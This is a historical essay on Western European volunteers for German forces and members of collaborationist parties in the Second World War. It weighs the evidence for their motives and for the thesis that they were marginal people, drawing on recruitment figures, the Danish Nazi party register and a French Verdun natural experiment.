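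Vichy dissolved the legion by law in December, but the Guéret barracks kept enlisting men until 16 February 1943. According to Chemins de mémoire, the barracks had issued nearly 1,400 registration numbers since July, or about 200 a month. This was no faster than recruitment at Versailles, which averaged about 370 numbers a month over three years, including repeat visits. Official backing does not seem to have produced a rush of volunteers, but Hitler banned the legion after only two months, so this was hardly a fair test.

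The volunteers could then return to civilian life or transfer to the LVF, and most went home. Some had evidently been willing to serve in a French force but not a German one. A related unit, the African Phalanx, raised only about 300 men to fight the Allies in Tunisia. It lost two-thirds of them in its first battle, in April 1943, and the authorities dissolved it.

### From the LVF to the Charlemagne Division

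The depot at Guéret, and later another at Montargis, issued only about 1,100 more LVF registration numbers between February 1943 and August 1944. In the autumn of 1943 the LVF regrouped as three battalions under Edgar Puaud, a former Foreign Legion officer who had joined the Tricolour Legion. He wanted to expand the regiment into a brigade, but his fourth battalion existed only on paper because he had too few recruits.

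By then the LVF was competing for recruits with the Waffen-SS and with the Milice, which let men fight communists at home in a French uniform. In July 1943 Laval signed a law allowing the Waffen-SS to recruit openly in France. Around 3,000 men volunteered for its French unit, later called the French SS Volunteer Assault Brigade. The brigade had 1,688 officers and men in July 1944, including some still in training. About 1,000 of them went to fight the Red Army in southern Poland that August. Barely 210 were left when the unit withdrew at the end of the month, though most of the rest had been wounded rather than killed.

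The LVF was also retreating. In late June 1944 between 600 and 800 of its men held a position on the river Bobr, in Belorussia, against the Soviet summer offensive. They lost fewer than 100 men there but many more on the way west. About 1,200 legionaries had gathered in Pomerania by August. Bene warns against counting all the rest as casualties, since many had stretched two weeks' leave into months and some turned up later. He cites a veterans' publication that gives about 500 dead and 800 deserters for the whole war. If those figures are right, about one legionary in seven deserted.

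On 1 September 1944 the Germans dissolved the LVF and transferred its men to the SS. Only officers could choose whether to transfer, and 20 of the 65 resigned. Most of the ordinary soldiers wanted to go home. Bene writes that 75 men openly refused to serve in the SS and that the Germans sent them to the Stutthof concentration camp. The number is uncertain because he takes it from Hans Werner Neulen, and *A European Anabasis* considers Neulen's documentation unsatisfactory.

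The new French SS formation, Charlemagne, became a division in February 1945 with 7,340 men. Its men came from these groups:

| Previous service | Men |
|---|---|
| LVF | About 1,200 |
| French SS brigade | Survivors and men still in training |
| Milice | About 2,500 |
| Navy, Nazi motor corps and Organisation Todt | More than 3,000 |

The figures do not give an exact total, because they come from different dates and Barbier also counts some of the sailors separately. But they show that almost every man came from an existing formation, so few can have been new recruits from civilian life. If about 2,500 were miliciens, around 4,800, or two-thirds of the division, had already been in German service. The miliciens were new to the German forces, but they had fled France with the retreating Germans and could not safely return.

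These transfers may have led to double counting in estimates of the dead. Barbier cites recent studies that put French deaths in the LVF and the SS at 8,000. If the LVF lost about 500 men, about 7,500 men would have to have died in the SS, which had only about 8,000 Frenchmen in all, many of whom survived to stand trial.

The division went to Pomerania in late February 1945, and the Red Army destroyed most of it within two weeks. Puaud disappeared there in early March. A small group of survivors went on to Berlin and fought there until the German surrender.

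## Why did the volunteers enlist?

Most volunteers probably had more than one reason for enlisting, and the reasons they gave depended on when they gave them and to whom. Belief in Nazism was more common than veterans later admitted. But most party members never enlisted, so belief alone seldom explains why a particular man signed up when he did. Hunger, boredom, trouble at home or a chance meeting with friends may explain that better.

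### What volunteers told different people

A volunteer on trial after the war had good reason to describe himself as young, poor and ignorant of politics, because political conviction made his offence look worse. After serving his sentence, he might still want the respect of his neighbours or old comrades, and during the Cold War the most respectable reason he could give for enlisting was to fight communism. Letters from the front were written without this hindsight, but military censors could open them, and soldiers also chose their words to suit the reader.

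For *SS'ers tussen waarheid en leugen*, Van Donselaar (1992) approached about fifteen Dutchmen whom special courts had punished for collaboration, and checked the interviews against their official files. Nearly all came off better in their own accounts than in the files. One man boasted of a slightly higher and earlier decoration than his file recorded. Another insisted that the court had held only his membership of a few organisations against him, but prosecutors had also accused him of using the NSB to build a career in his trade. The one man whose account matched his file in the smallest details, a Waffen-SS veteran, had also moved furthest from his old opinions.

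Wartime documents can mislead too. A former Eastern Front soldier who refused Van Donselaar an interview had written many letters from a military hospital. He told one correspondent that he was an idealist, eager to fight and confined to bed against his will, but told another that he would do everything he could to stay in hospital to avoid going to the front. A historian who found only the first letter would have counted him as an idealist.

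Some of these men hid their beliefs after the war, but others hid their ambition and claimed to have been more idealistic than they were. The same problem affects the best-known Dutch interviews, which Armando and Sleutelaar (1967) published in *De SS'ers*. They held long conversations with seven men and a woman, all anonymous and none willing to disown the past. They cut their own questions from the text and let each person approve it. Van Donselaar knew a good deal about one of the eight from other research, and found him less idealistic, less adventurous and more opportunistic than he had presented himself as being.

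Published memoirs are also a limited source because they come only from people who could write a book and find a publisher. Philippe Carrard's *The French Who Fought for Hitler* (2010) analyses French volunteers' memoirs as pieces of writing, including how the veterans justify a choice that most French people regard as treason. Carrard finds little remorse in them. Such memoirs are good evidence of how unrepentant veterans wanted to be seen, but they come from a tiny fraction of the 12,600 or so Frenchmen who served.

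| Source | What a volunteer had reason to stress | What he had reason to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime letters | Whatever suited the reader | Fear, and criticism of the Germans |
| Statements at trial | Youth, poverty, ignorance | Nazi conviction |
| Later interviews and memoirs | Anticommunism, patriotism, comradeship | Nazi conviction, ambition, crimes |

### What the dates rule out

Dates of enlistment are useful as evidence of motive because they don't depend on a volunteer's honesty. Germany had a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union until 22 June 1941, so nobody who enlisted before then can have done so to join a crusade in the East. About 1,400 Dutchmen, 500 to 800 Flemings and at most 500 Norwegians enlisted before that date, in each case roughly a tenth or less of the men who eventually served.

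Many of these early volunteers, who joined the army that had just occupied their country, were probably convinced Nazis. But recruiters had found some of the Flemings in labour camps in northern France, and others enlisted because the leader of the VNV had told his followers to.

Recruitment rose after the invasion of the Soviet Union, as would be expected if anticommunism mattered. But at the same time, new national legions opened that were easier to get into than the SS, and the local parties campaigned hard to fill them. It is therefore impossible to tell from the rise how many men joined because of the new enemy and how many because the terms were easier.

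Later recruits seem to have been less political. One of the men in *De SS'ers*, an Amsterdammer who enlisted in 1942 at 21, said that earlier volunteers were driven more by political conviction, while those who joined from 1942 on were desperate. He had an interest in saying so, because it put the Nazis in an earlier group than his own. But Vermeersch describes a similar change among the Walloons, and Vinen finds one in the French Milice. The pattern probably holds for the average recruit, though some convinced Nazis also joined late.

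### Nazi conviction

The best large-scale evidence that volunteers held Nazi convictions is their party membership before enlistment. In *Heroes and Villains*, an article on Norwegian memory of the war, Sørlie (2021) writes that the roughly 4,500 Norwegian volunteers came primarily from Nasjonal Samling. Rex supplied almost all of the first Walloon volunteers. Danish recruits also came mainly from Nazi circles, and this finding does not rest on veterans' memories alone, because Bundgård Christensen, Poulsen and Scharff Smith used wartime letters and diaries as well as interviews.

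Dutch evidence seems to point the other way, since no more than 30 per cent of the Dutch volunteers belonged to the NSB. But some believers were not party members. Van Roekel studied Dutch volunteers largely through the writings of nineteen of them, which he checked against the national archives where he could. Most of these writings are diary fragments, and the book's publisher, Vernon Press, also mentions letters, notes and memoirs. He used SS personnel sheets from 1941 to 1944 to find the ages, home regions and occupations of a much larger group. The sheets help show how typical the nineteen writers were, but a man's birth date or occupation doesn't show what he believed.

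One of the nineteen, whom Van Roekel calls Ansink, was born in Rotterdam in 1919. After the defeat he was unemployed, then worked for a reconstruction service for former soldiers that the authorities had created in July 1940. During that time he became a National Socialist. He did not join the NSB until the end of 1943, followed in April 1944 by the Dutch SS, the political organisation linked to the party. A count of party members in 1942 would have missed him. The number of similar cases is unknown, and nineteen writers are far too few to give a percentage.

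Conviction was probably strongest among foreign officers. Martin Gutmann's *Building a Nazi Europe* (2017) argues that the Danes, Swedes and Swiss who held leading positions in the SS were educated, well-travelled believers who wanted to help build a Nazi Europe, not adventurers or misfits. Germany never occupied Sweden or Switzerland, so the men from those countries did not join to escape forced labour or please an occupier. But the SS had good reason to promote foreigners who shared its aims, so its officers are a poor guide to the motives of ordinary soldiers.

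Research from Norway also provides strong evidence that volunteers held Nazi beliefs while they served. In 2005, after a television report about possible Norwegian involvement in atrocities, the government commissioned a large research project from the Norwegian Center for Holocaust and Minority Studies. According to Sørlie, whose book on the volunteers came out of the project, the researchers concluded that the men had absorbed Nazi ideas and values to a great extent and that many took part in the regime's crimes.

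The Waffen-SS trained its men in Nazi ideology, which is the main objection to using this as evidence of motive. A soldier who wrote like a Nazi in 1943 may have learned to do so after he enlisted, as De Baedts argues of the Flemish letter-writers. That is less likely where most recruits had already belonged to a fascist party, as in Norway. The objection is much more serious for the Dutch. The Amsterdam recruit remembered political lessons at his training camp in Alsace, but said that he didn't understand them and that only a few men took them seriously. The others thought those few were trying to please the German officers.

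### Anticommunism

Veterans most stressed anticommunism as their motive, often together with patriotism. Norwegian veterans also cited sympathy for Finland. Sørlie traces how this account reached the public. In 1972 Frode Halle, a former SS officer, edited a book about the Norwegian volunteers for an established publisher and persuaded a retired general, Norway's wartime chief of defence, to write a conciliatory foreword. The first academic study, by Svein Blindheim, followed in 1977. Blindheim was a well-known resistance veteran, so readers had little reason to suspect him of excusing Nazis. He acknowledged the volunteers' Nazi outlook, but in Sørlie's view he accepted too much of their own account and played down the role of ideology in their decision to enlist.

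The veterans did not necessarily invent their anticommunism, since there are signs of it from long before their trials. Recruiters had promised Norwegians that they would fight in Finland, which suggests the recruiters expected this to attract volunteers. The men of the Netherlands Legion wrote their slogan about Stalin on the train in July 1941. Catholic Flemings and Walloons already feared communism before the war.

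Anticommunism, though, was probably not usually a separate motive from Nazism. The same Dutch train also carried an antisemitic slogan, and Nazi propaganda presented Bolshevism as a Jewish conspiracy. The quotation in the title of Van Roekel's book, "As political soldiers we face Moscow's hordes", combines anticommunism with the SS's own term for the kind of man it wanted, "political soldier". A veteran could therefore truthfully say that he had gone to fight communism without mentioning his other beliefs.

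Anticommunism was also far too widespread to explain why so few people enlisted. La Rocque's anticommunist French Social Party alone had many times more members than the French legion had applicants. Most of Western Europe's conservatives, Catholics and social democrats also opposed communism, but hardly any of them enlisted. Those who did had to fear communism and also accept fighting it alongside Germany.

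Some veterans became anticommunists only after they enlisted. The Amsterdam recruit said that he had enlisted without any political conviction. In the 1960s, he said that Hitler's regime was child's play compared with communism, and that he therefore had no regrets about fighting in the East. If he had described only his later views, he would have looked like a typical anticommunist volunteer.

### Nationalism

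Nationalist volunteers hoped that fighting beside Germany would earn their country a better place in a German-led Europe. This motive is clearest in the national legions, where recruiters promised the men their own officers or uniforms. Their anger when Germany broke these promises is good evidence that many had taken them seriously. It is better evidence than a later memoir, because a volunteer who complained to a German officer in 1941 gained nothing and got into trouble.

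*A Brotherhood of Unequals* (Janz, 2026) compares the recruitment, training and motives of volunteers from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The SS courted them as Germanic brothers but separated them by language, gave them little share in command and never treated them as equals. Janz argues that the SS failed to replace their national loyalties or unite them around one ideology.

The men could still be ideological. A Fleming who wanted a Nazi Flanders or a Dutchman who wanted a Nazi Netherlands could resent a German sergeant and still be a Nazi. In her study of convicted Flemings, Sax found that believers saw no conflict between nationalism and Nazism, so it makes little sense to ask whether such men were nationalists or Nazis.

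Some volunteers certainly put their nation first, including the Flemish "rebels" who refused the SS oath and the men of Vichy's Tricolour Legion who went home rather than join a German regiment. Both groups were small. Nationalism is also hard to accept as the main reason volunteers joined the SS after its plans to absorb their countries had become clear. Degrelle, for example, declared the Walloons a Germanic people during his largest recruiting drive.

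### Adventure

Many volunteers were very young, as Carrein's Flemish lists show. The occupation had closed off most of the ordinary ways young men could leave home and see the world. Ansink had worked his passage to South America, Central America and the West Indies at seventeen. The Amsterdam recruit described himself and his comrades as boys who wanted adventure, had trouble at home or could not settle to anything.

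The Dutch artist Jan Montyn volunteered for the German navy in the Second World War and later fought in Korea, where the Dutch were on the American side. It is hard to find a political cause, except perhaps anticommunism, that explains both choices. His own stories may be unreliable. A man who served with him in Korea told Van Donselaar that Montyn used to show him his letters home, which were exciting but usually much exaggerated and sometimes pure fantasy.

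Adventure was also a convenient excuse for veterans, because it made enlistment look like a youthful mistake and let them remember their service fondly without defending Nazism. According to Sørlie, Norwegian veterans had partly succeeded by 1990 in presenting themselves as adventurous young patriots who had fought a noble war.

The resistance also offered adventure, so a wish for danger does not explain why a man chose the German side. But the resistance was much harder to join, since an underground group had to trust a stranger before it let him in, whereas the Waffen-SS had recruiting offices and posters. According to HistoryNet, the Dutch armed resistance had 5,000 to 12,000 members, most of whom joined in the last year of the war. In 1941 or 1942, a restless young Dutchman with no political views could find the SS far more easily. He still had to think that fighting for the occupier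 was acceptable, and most young Dutchmen did not.

### Pay, food and support for families

The clearest comparison with civilian wages is for the Milice, whose full-time guards served in France and could earn nearly twice as much as a factory worker. Pay is a weaker explanation for men who went to the Eastern Front. Flemings who only wanted money could earn more in safer German services than in the Waffen-SS.

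Food may have mattered more than money. The Amsterdam recruit had no steady work when he met acquaintances on leave from the SS. They were neatly dressed and well fed, while he looked like a tramp and had little to eat. On the day his group left for training, each man received a whole loaf, sausage, a packet of butter and a handful of cigarettes. A band led them to the station, and along the way he saw people he knew and felt deeply ashamed, which suggests he understood what other Amsterdammers thought of his choice.

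A married man also had to consider how his family would live while he was away. Belgian parties and the SS ran welfare offices for soldiers' families, and Dutch NSB families with a son at the front often received extra ration coupons. Such help could make it possible for men who already wanted to enlist to do so, but there is less evidence that it persuaded others.

### Escape from trouble or forced labour

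Enlisting could get a man out of a prison camp, a German factory or a difficult home. Recruiters in the labour camps relied on this, and Dutch men could avoid both forced labour in Germany and the Eastern Front by joining the Landstorm. The French legion's many rejections on "moral" grounds suggest that many applicants had troubles they wanted to escape.

France also provides some of the best evidence against this explanation. After Vichy introduced compulsory labour in Germany in February 1943, the legion's recruitment fell to about 60 registration numbers a month, less than a fifth of its three-year average. It should have risen if the legion had been an attractive way to avoid that labour. The Milice and the French Waffen-SS were competing for the same men by then, but far more young Frenchmen went into hiding than volunteered for the SS.

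Denmark also counts against the argument. Danes were not conscripted to work in Germany, yet about three in every thousand applied to join the Waffen-SS. Forced labour cannot have been necessary for people to volunteer, though it may well have changed who did so in the countries that had it.

It is unclear whether the Amsterdam recruit enlisted to avoid labour service. When he met his acquaintances, he was already carrying forged papers that exempted him from it. But relying on false papers was unsafe, and nobody would look for him as a labour dodger if he joined the SS.

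### Friends, family and colleagues

The Amsterdammer enlisted on the day of that meeting and was in the SS two days later. He said that the men had simply told him to come and join them, and that he had felt alone. Personal contact like this can explain why one man enlisted and another with the same opinions did not. It fits Andenæs's observation that joining Nasjonal Samling often seemed to depend on a person's surroundings.

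Political associates could also press men to enlist, as Rexist officials did when they questioned party members about joining the Walloon Legion. A member who enlisted after such an interview might have been a convinced Nazi, but he also knew that his comrades would disapprove if he refused.

Families more often discouraged men from enlisting. The Amsterdammer knew he could not tell his family he was enlisting, so he said he was going to sea. His late father had been a Protestant conservative and a royalist, and the son had grown up thinking of the Germans as enemies. In families that already supported the NSB or Nasjonal Samling, a son who enlisted might win approval. This helps explain why so many volunteers came from party families, but it also makes it hard to separate the influence of relatives from shared beliefs.

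According to Gogstad (2008), in *Gjemt eller glemt?*, about 500 Norwegian women volunteered for the German Red Cross in order to help the wounded. The Czech Academy of Sciences gives twice that number, perhaps partly because Gogstad leaves out women in other German medical services. Probably fewer than one in ten of the volunteers was a qualified nurse. Most had a short training or none, and the Germans trained them further in Germany.

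Norway was desperately short of nurses, so a woman who only wanted to care for patients had plenty to do at home. But Norwegian hospitals had less use for unqualified women, and the German Red Cross offered them training and a chance to travel. Gogstad also notes that some women who worked in German hospitals and convalescent homes in Norway volunteered after persuasion or pressure. Only a limited number of the volunteers served at the front, although their popular name, "front sisters", makes them all sound like idealists who did.

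### Why the percentages disagree

A single volunteer, such as Ansink, could fit almost every explanation for enlisting. His family lost its wealth after his father died, and he left school against advice and failed in a series of jobs. He also travelled, lost his home in the German bombing of Rotterdam, was unemployed, and became a National Socialist. He wrote his account in prison in spring 1946, when he had reason to dwell on his misfortunes. Even if every detail is true, nobody could say which of these things led him to volunteer, and he may not have known himself.

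The percentages depend on how a researcher counts motives. A researcher who assigns each man one main motive gets shares that add up to 100 per cent, but has to decide which motive mattered most. If men can have several motives, the shares can add up to more. Among the convicted Flemings Sax studied, 68 per cent had an ideological motive and 60 per cent a personal one. These figures add up to more than 100 because 28 per cent had both. Someone could cite her study to call the group either mostly idealists or mostly opportunists.

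The same problem may explain why wartime and later estimates seem to conflict. In autumn 1941 the German military administration judged that 30 to 40 per cent of the French volunteers were idealists. Sax found ideological motives in 68 per cent of her sample, but only 40 per cent had ideological motives alone. If the Germans counted only men with no other motive as idealists, the two estimates are close. They describe different groups in different countries, so the match could be a coincidence.

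Why a man was willing to serve Germany is also a separate question from why he enlisted on a given day. Millions of people in occupied Europe were hungry, bored or afraid of forced labour, but only about one in a thousand enlisted. The volunteers differed in finding a German uniform acceptable. Many accepted it out of Nazi or nationalist conviction. Others, like the Amsterdam recruit, may have accepted it out of little more than indifference and an early impression that the German soldiers were polite and disciplined.

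## Were the members marginal people?

Collaborationists were few in every country, but the best membership records give little support to the idea that they came from the bottom of society. The marginality thesis holds that they were mainly poor, failed, criminal or socially isolated people. It combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that the members were few, that they differed socially from other people, and that they were failures or criminals.

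Several accounts portray the members as marginal in some sense. De Jong described the NSB as an isolated and hated minority, and Jankowski thinks the wartime PPF became increasingly idle and criminal. Danish officials thought mental illness might partly explain collaboration. After the liberation, the prison service set up a scientific investigation of collaborators, with criminological, psychiatric and psychological branches. The first aim of the psychiatric branch, according to Mortensson's *Psykiatrisk Undersøgelse af mandlige Landssvigere i Danmark*, was to find out how common mental disorders were among the men and what kinds they had.

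The thesis that collaborationists were marginal was probably convenient for many people after the war. If collaborationists were misfits, they revealed little about their nation. Officials and businessmen who had worked with the Germans for other reasons could point to a group quite unlike themselves. The thesis also suited defendants, because poverty was a better excuse in court than political belief. This convenience is a good reason to check the thesis, but it doesn't make it false.

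### How few they were

The table compares each party's peak wartime membership with the population it recruited from.

| Party | Peak wartime membership | Population | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasjonal Samling (Norway) | 43,400 | 3.0 million | 1.4% |
| VNV (Flanders) | 41,000–46,000 | 4.2 million | 1.0–1.1% |
| NSB (Netherlands) | Over 75,000 | 9.0 million | 0.8% |
| DNSAP (Denmark) | 21,500 | 3.9 million | 0.55% |
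| PPF and RNP (France) | About 50,000 | 40 million | 0.1% |

Rex is missing because its wartime membership is poorly documented. The Norwegian figure excludes the youth wing, and including it would raise the share to about 1.7 per cent.

The French figure may be too low. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Heroes and Villains*, reproduces a critique by French historians who put the PPF alone at 40,000 to 50,000 members, about twice the estimate used here. If they are right, the two French parties had at most 80,000 members, or 0.2 per cent of the population, and France would still come last.

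Peak membership also understates how many people were involved, because members came and went. Just over 60,000 Norwegians, about 2 per cent of the population, belonged to Nasjonal Samling at some point during the occupation. Djursaa estimates that about 40,000 Danes, or 1 per cent, belonged to the DNSAP at some point between 1930 and 1945. That is still few people, but twice the party's peak membership.

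Denmark has the most complete figures for comparing different degrees of commitment. The DNSAP's vote in 1943 was about 2 per cent of the electorate, but the table below uses the whole population as the base so that the rows are comparable.

| What people did | Number | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the DNSAP in March 1943 | 43,309 | 1.1% |
| Belonged to the DNSAP in March 1943 | 21,500 | 0.55% |
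| Applied to the Waffen-SS during the war | About 12,000 | 0.3% |
| Served in the Waffen-SS | About 6,000 | 0.15% |

Each number is about half the one above it. This is roughly what one would expect if people became less willing to act as the personal risk rose, from voting in secret to facing death at the front.

The number halves at the last step because the SS turned away willing men who did not meet its standards. The earlier figures are hard to compare directly with those for the Waffen-SS. The electorate excluded Danes under 25, who could enlist, and included women, who could not fight. The Waffen-SS figures also cover the whole war, while those for votes and members are for a single month. If we count everyone who was ever a member, almost as many Danes joined the party as voted for it in 1943, and the large drop comes between joining the party and applying to fight.

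To find out whether collaborationists were unusual, we have to compare them with the people around them. Their small numbers don't show that they were strange. The Dutch armed resistance was much smaller than the NSB, and we don't conclude from its size that resisters were failures.

### The register of the Danish Nazi party

Resistance workers seized the DNSAP's offices on 4 May 1945 and kept its files as they found them. The archive moved several times before the police handed it to the Danish state archives in 1955. It includes the original application forms, on which new members gave their age, occupation and address. Djursaa took a random sample of 10 per cent of these forms and looked up the same people in the party's other files. She decided against taking forms at regular intervals after discovering that the party had at times given blocks of membership numbers to particular regions.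 That method could have included too many people from one place.

An earlier study shows how much the choice of records matters. Just after the war, resistance workers illegally published a list of DNSAP members, and in 1947 two students at Copenhagen University used it for a sociological study of the party. The list contains only about half the members, though people long believed it was complete. Nobody knows exactly why the other half is missing, so the list can't safely be used as a sample either. Djursaa checked the students' results against a card index sorted by occupation and judged them unreliable.

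Her material is weakest for the years before 1934. The party's first leader appears to have taken the membership lists with him when he lost the post in 1933, so most of the early members in the archive are people who signed up again under Clausen. Those who left with the old leader are largely missing.

#### Age and sex

A group is over-represented if the ratio of its share of the members to its share of the population is above 1. In 1935, for example, people aged 21 to 25 made up 21 per cent of the DNSAP but only 11 per cent of the population, a ratio of 1.9.

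| Age | Population | Members, 1935 | Ratio, 1935 | Members, 1945 | Ratio, 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 14% | 17% | 1.2 | 11% | 0.8 |
| 21–25 | 11% | 21% | 1.9 | 15% | 1.4 |
| 26–30 | 11% | 18% | 1.6 | 15% | 1.4 |
| 31–40 | 21% | 19% | 0.9 | 24% | 1.1 |
| Over 40 | 43% | 26% | 0.6 | 35% | 0.8 |

The party's members were clearly young in 1935, but by 1945 their ages were much closer to those of the general population. The typical age of new recruits hardly changed, and the party grew older because long-standing members aged and younger ones tended to leave sooner. Djursaa points out that a young membership is typical of fascist parties, but perhaps also of any new party, so the 1935 figures are poor evidence that the members were misfits.

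Sex made a larger difference. Women were about 10 per cent of the membership in the early 1930s and about 30 per cent by the end, averaging 21 per cent over the whole period. Even at the end, their ratio was only about 0.6. They made up 29 per cent of members in the capital and 13 per cent in the countryside.

One explanation Djursaa suggests for the rise is that the party increasingly recruited within closed circles as its members became more isolated during the occupation. Members who had lost their friends could still recruit their wives, for example. De Wever suspects that something similar happened in the VNV. If this is right, isolation was partly a result of joining, and an investigator who met an isolated Danish Nazi in 1945 could easily have mistaken his isolation for the reason he had joined.

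#### Town and country

The DNSAP began as a rural party and ended as an urban one. Of the people who joined between 1931 and 1933, 60 per cent lived in the countryside and 5 per cent in Copenhagen and its suburbs. By 1940–41 the shares were 20 and 39 per cent. In the last two years of the war only 10 per cent of recruits came from the countryside. The shift began well before the Germans arrived, but the occupation sped it up.

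In 1942–43, 23 per cent of new members lived abroad, and Djursaa labels this group as workers in Germany. They lived in a country where joining a Nazi party was normal and possibly useful. Of the people in the Danish register, they are perhaps the most likely to have joined because they were cut off from their usual surroundings. But they also show that not everyone who joined in those years was responding to conditions in Denmark.

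#### Class

The class background of recruits also changed over time. Djursaa found little remarkable about the party's class composition over the whole period, although she hadn't yet been able to compare it properly with the Danish population. But members of higher status tended to join earlier. By the end of 1940, 85 per cent of members from the lower part of the upper class had joined, compared with 68 per cent of those from the middle of the middle class and 50 per cent of those from the middle of the working class.

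Votes in Copenhagen changed in the same way. In 1935 the DNSAP did better in well-off districts where the Conservatives were strong, and won almost no votes in working-class ones. By 1943 this difference had disappeared. Larsen found a similar order of joining in the Norwegian register. So the people who built these parties, when membership brought few rewards, were better off than those who joined later, which is the opposite of what the marginality thesis would predict.

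The table of joining dates leaves out everyone below the middle of the working class, so it does not show when the poorest members joined. Members also count as early if they joined by the end of 1940, nearly nine months into the occupation, so some of the well-off early members may have joined only after Germany had won.

#### Who left

About 67 per cent of everyone who joined the DNSAP had left before May 1945. This figure agrees with her other estimates. She counted about 42,000 membership cards, of which 3,000 to 3,700 belonged to people who had joined a second time. The 12,500 or so members who remained at the end of the war were therefore just under a third of the people who had ever joined.

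Some groups left more readily than others:

| Group | Share that left |
|---|---|
| Salaried employees | 80% |
| People in trade | 75% |
| Housewives, students and people in farming | Just under 60% |
| Members in the capital | 76% |
| Members in other towns | 66% |
| Members in the countryside | 55% |

Many shopkeepers and salaried employees left the party, perhaps because shopkeepers could lose customers and employees could lose their jobs. Farmers depended less on what other people thought of them. The members who remained in 1945 were more rural than all those who had joined, and included fewer office workers and traders, so a study of the final membership would miss many of the people with the most ordinary urban jobs.

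Most members left the party, which also counts against the image of it as a refuge for people with nowhere else to go. Far fewer people left Nasjonal Samling, but its members had less to gain by resigning.

Djursaa didn't expect class or economic conditions to explain much about who joined the DNSAP. In countries where fascism became a mass movement, it may have attracted whole groups with a common grievance. The DNSAP never became a mass movement, so she thought its members might have had more individual reasons for joining. Some could therefore have been failures or loners, but that would need evidence about each person.

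### Criminals and failures

Djursaa tested the Danish register's information on previous convictions in a pilot study, found it unreliable and left it out.

Danish research on collaborators' criminal backgrounds relied on convicted people. The criminologist Karl O. Christiansen published a sociological study of treason offences in 1955, which also examined the ages of DNSAP members. Danmarks Statistik's *Retsopgøret med landssvigerne* (1958) covers convicted collaborators' ages, occupations and earlier crimes. But belonging to the DNSAP was not an offence in Denmark, so members who only paid their dues and went to meetings would not appear among the convicted. The convicted included soldiers and war profiteers, who probably differed a good deal from each other and from the party's members, so their rate of earlier crime would be weak evidence about those members.

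Norway provides better evidence, because its courts punished people for membership of Nasjonal Samling alone. Statistisk Sentralbyrå found that 7.9 per cent of the punished men had a criminal record. Even if the true share was twice that, more than four in five had none, so the claim that the party consisted mainly of criminals is very hard to defend.

The evidence that members were marginal people is stronger for some armed groups, especially in France. The LVF rejected more than a fifth of applications on "moral" grounds, although the men who served were presumably more respectable. The Milice probably attracted some petty criminals by promising shorter sentences.

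Failure is harder to define than crime, but the evidence for poverty is again stronger for men who fought than for party members. Many of the later Walloon volunteers were unemployed, and most of the Flemish volunteers with a known occupation were workers. The parties, by contrast, included Norwegian officers and businessmen, Danish salaried employees and self-employed tradesmen in Winterswijk. A butcher with his own shop could be in debt or resent his neighbours, but he was not at the bottom of society.

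Many accounts of collaborationists as a whole rest on trial files, which over-represent serious offenders. These files can also make the accused look more isolated than they were, since investigators questioned people who had complaints, and fewer people wanted to defend a traitor.

The Netherlands has a very large collection of such files. They come from the special courts and investigators that dealt with collaboration after the war, and they also cover people who were investigated but never tried. Researchers had to apply for access until the general restriction on the files ended in January 2025.

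Wider access should make it easier to test the findings of Damsma and Schumacher in Amsterdam and of Kooy in Winterswijk. Researchers could take a random sample of NSB members from a whole province, record their occupations and families, and compare them with the census. Letters from neighbours and colleagues could show how often members had ordinary friendships. Researchers should draw the sample from the party's membership records and then look for each person's file, because a sample drawn from the files alone would leave out members who had never come to the investigators' attention.

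The archive can't settle why people joined, because those who gave statements were as self-interested as those in any other trial record. Each file also began with an accusation, which investigators sometimes dropped, so a name in the archive does not show that the person collaborated.

### Towns whose soldiers had served under Pétain

*Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a French town's experience of the First World War affected how many of its people collaborated in the Second. If collaborationists were outsiders with few ties to their neighbours, their town's shared past should have made little difference.

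The economists counted collaborators using a 2,106-page list from 1944–45, which they attribute to French military intelligence. It contains 95,314 names, including 17,968 members of the RNP, 15,404 of the Milice and 9,403 of the PPF. Another 5,274 people had worked for the Gestapo. The economists matched about 90,000 of the people to a place of birth or residence.

They then used the battle of Verdun as a natural experiment, in which something close to chance sorts people into groups. Before 1914 most French infantry regiments recruited from a particular district, so each of France's 34,947 municipalities was linked to one or more regiments. Pétain took command at Verdun on 26 February 1916, largely because he was available. He rotated regiments through the battle quickly, to rest them before their losses became too heavy. The commander-in-chief, Joffre, chose which regiments went and when,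 according to the needs of the war. By the time the army promoted Pétain out of direct command on 1 May, 92 regiments had served under him. The rotation continued under other generals.

Whether a town's regiment arrived in April or June should therefore have had nothing to do with its politics. Towns in the two groups had in fact voted much the same way in 1914. In simplified form, the economists estimated this equation:

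**log[(collaborators + 1) / (population + 1)] = a + b × V + c × P + controls**

*V* is the share of a town's regiments that fought at Verdun at any time, and *P* is the share that fought there under Pétain. The controls include the town's population, 1914 votes and department, so the comparison is mostly between towns in the same part of France. The estimate of *b* was close to zero, so fighting at Verdun made no clear difference by itself. The estimate of *c* was 0.069, which the economists describe as 7 per cent more collaborators per head.

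The 7 per cent applies to the number of collaborators plus one, so it does not mean that a typical municipality had 7 per cent more collaborators. The averages in the *Online Appendix* imply that more than half of the municipalities had nobody on the list. (On one scale, a municipality with a single name scores 0.88, but the average for all municipalities is 0.41.) Zero has no logarithm, so the study adds one to every count before taking logarithms.

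#### Rival explanations

Cagé and colleagues found that these towns had lost about the same share of their population in the First World War as other towns, so a stronger desire to avoid another war with Germany at any price because of heavier losses is unlikely to explain the result. Adjusting for these deaths did not change the result, nor did adjusting for the fighting in 1940 or for whether the town was in the unoccupied zone.

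The economists found no increase in collaboration for regiments that had served at Verdun in other periods of two or three months, so time at Verdun alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. Towns whose regiments had served under Pétain elsewhere didn't have more collaborators either.

The appendix to the published version contains further checks:

| Comparison | Estimated difference |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 7% |
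| Excluding collaborators who had moved from their birthplace | 6% |
| Only towns close to a border between recruiting districts | 11% |
| Using other lists of collaborators | 6% |

The comparison along the borders is attractive because neighbouring villages usually have a lot in common, but it is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1 to 21 per cent. The other lists came from the OSS, the American wartime intelligence service, and from separate records of LVF volunteers.

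#### The historians' objections

French historians attacked the study before the *American Economic Review* accepted it. Their main complaint is that by 1916 the army had mixed men from different districts in the same regiments to replace its losses. They looked at soldiers called up with the class of 1914 through the recruiting office at Châteauroux who died before the end of 1916, and found that only 10 per cent were serving in the town's own regiment when they died. If this was typical, many men from "Pétain's towns" never served under Pétain at Verdun, and many men from other towns did.

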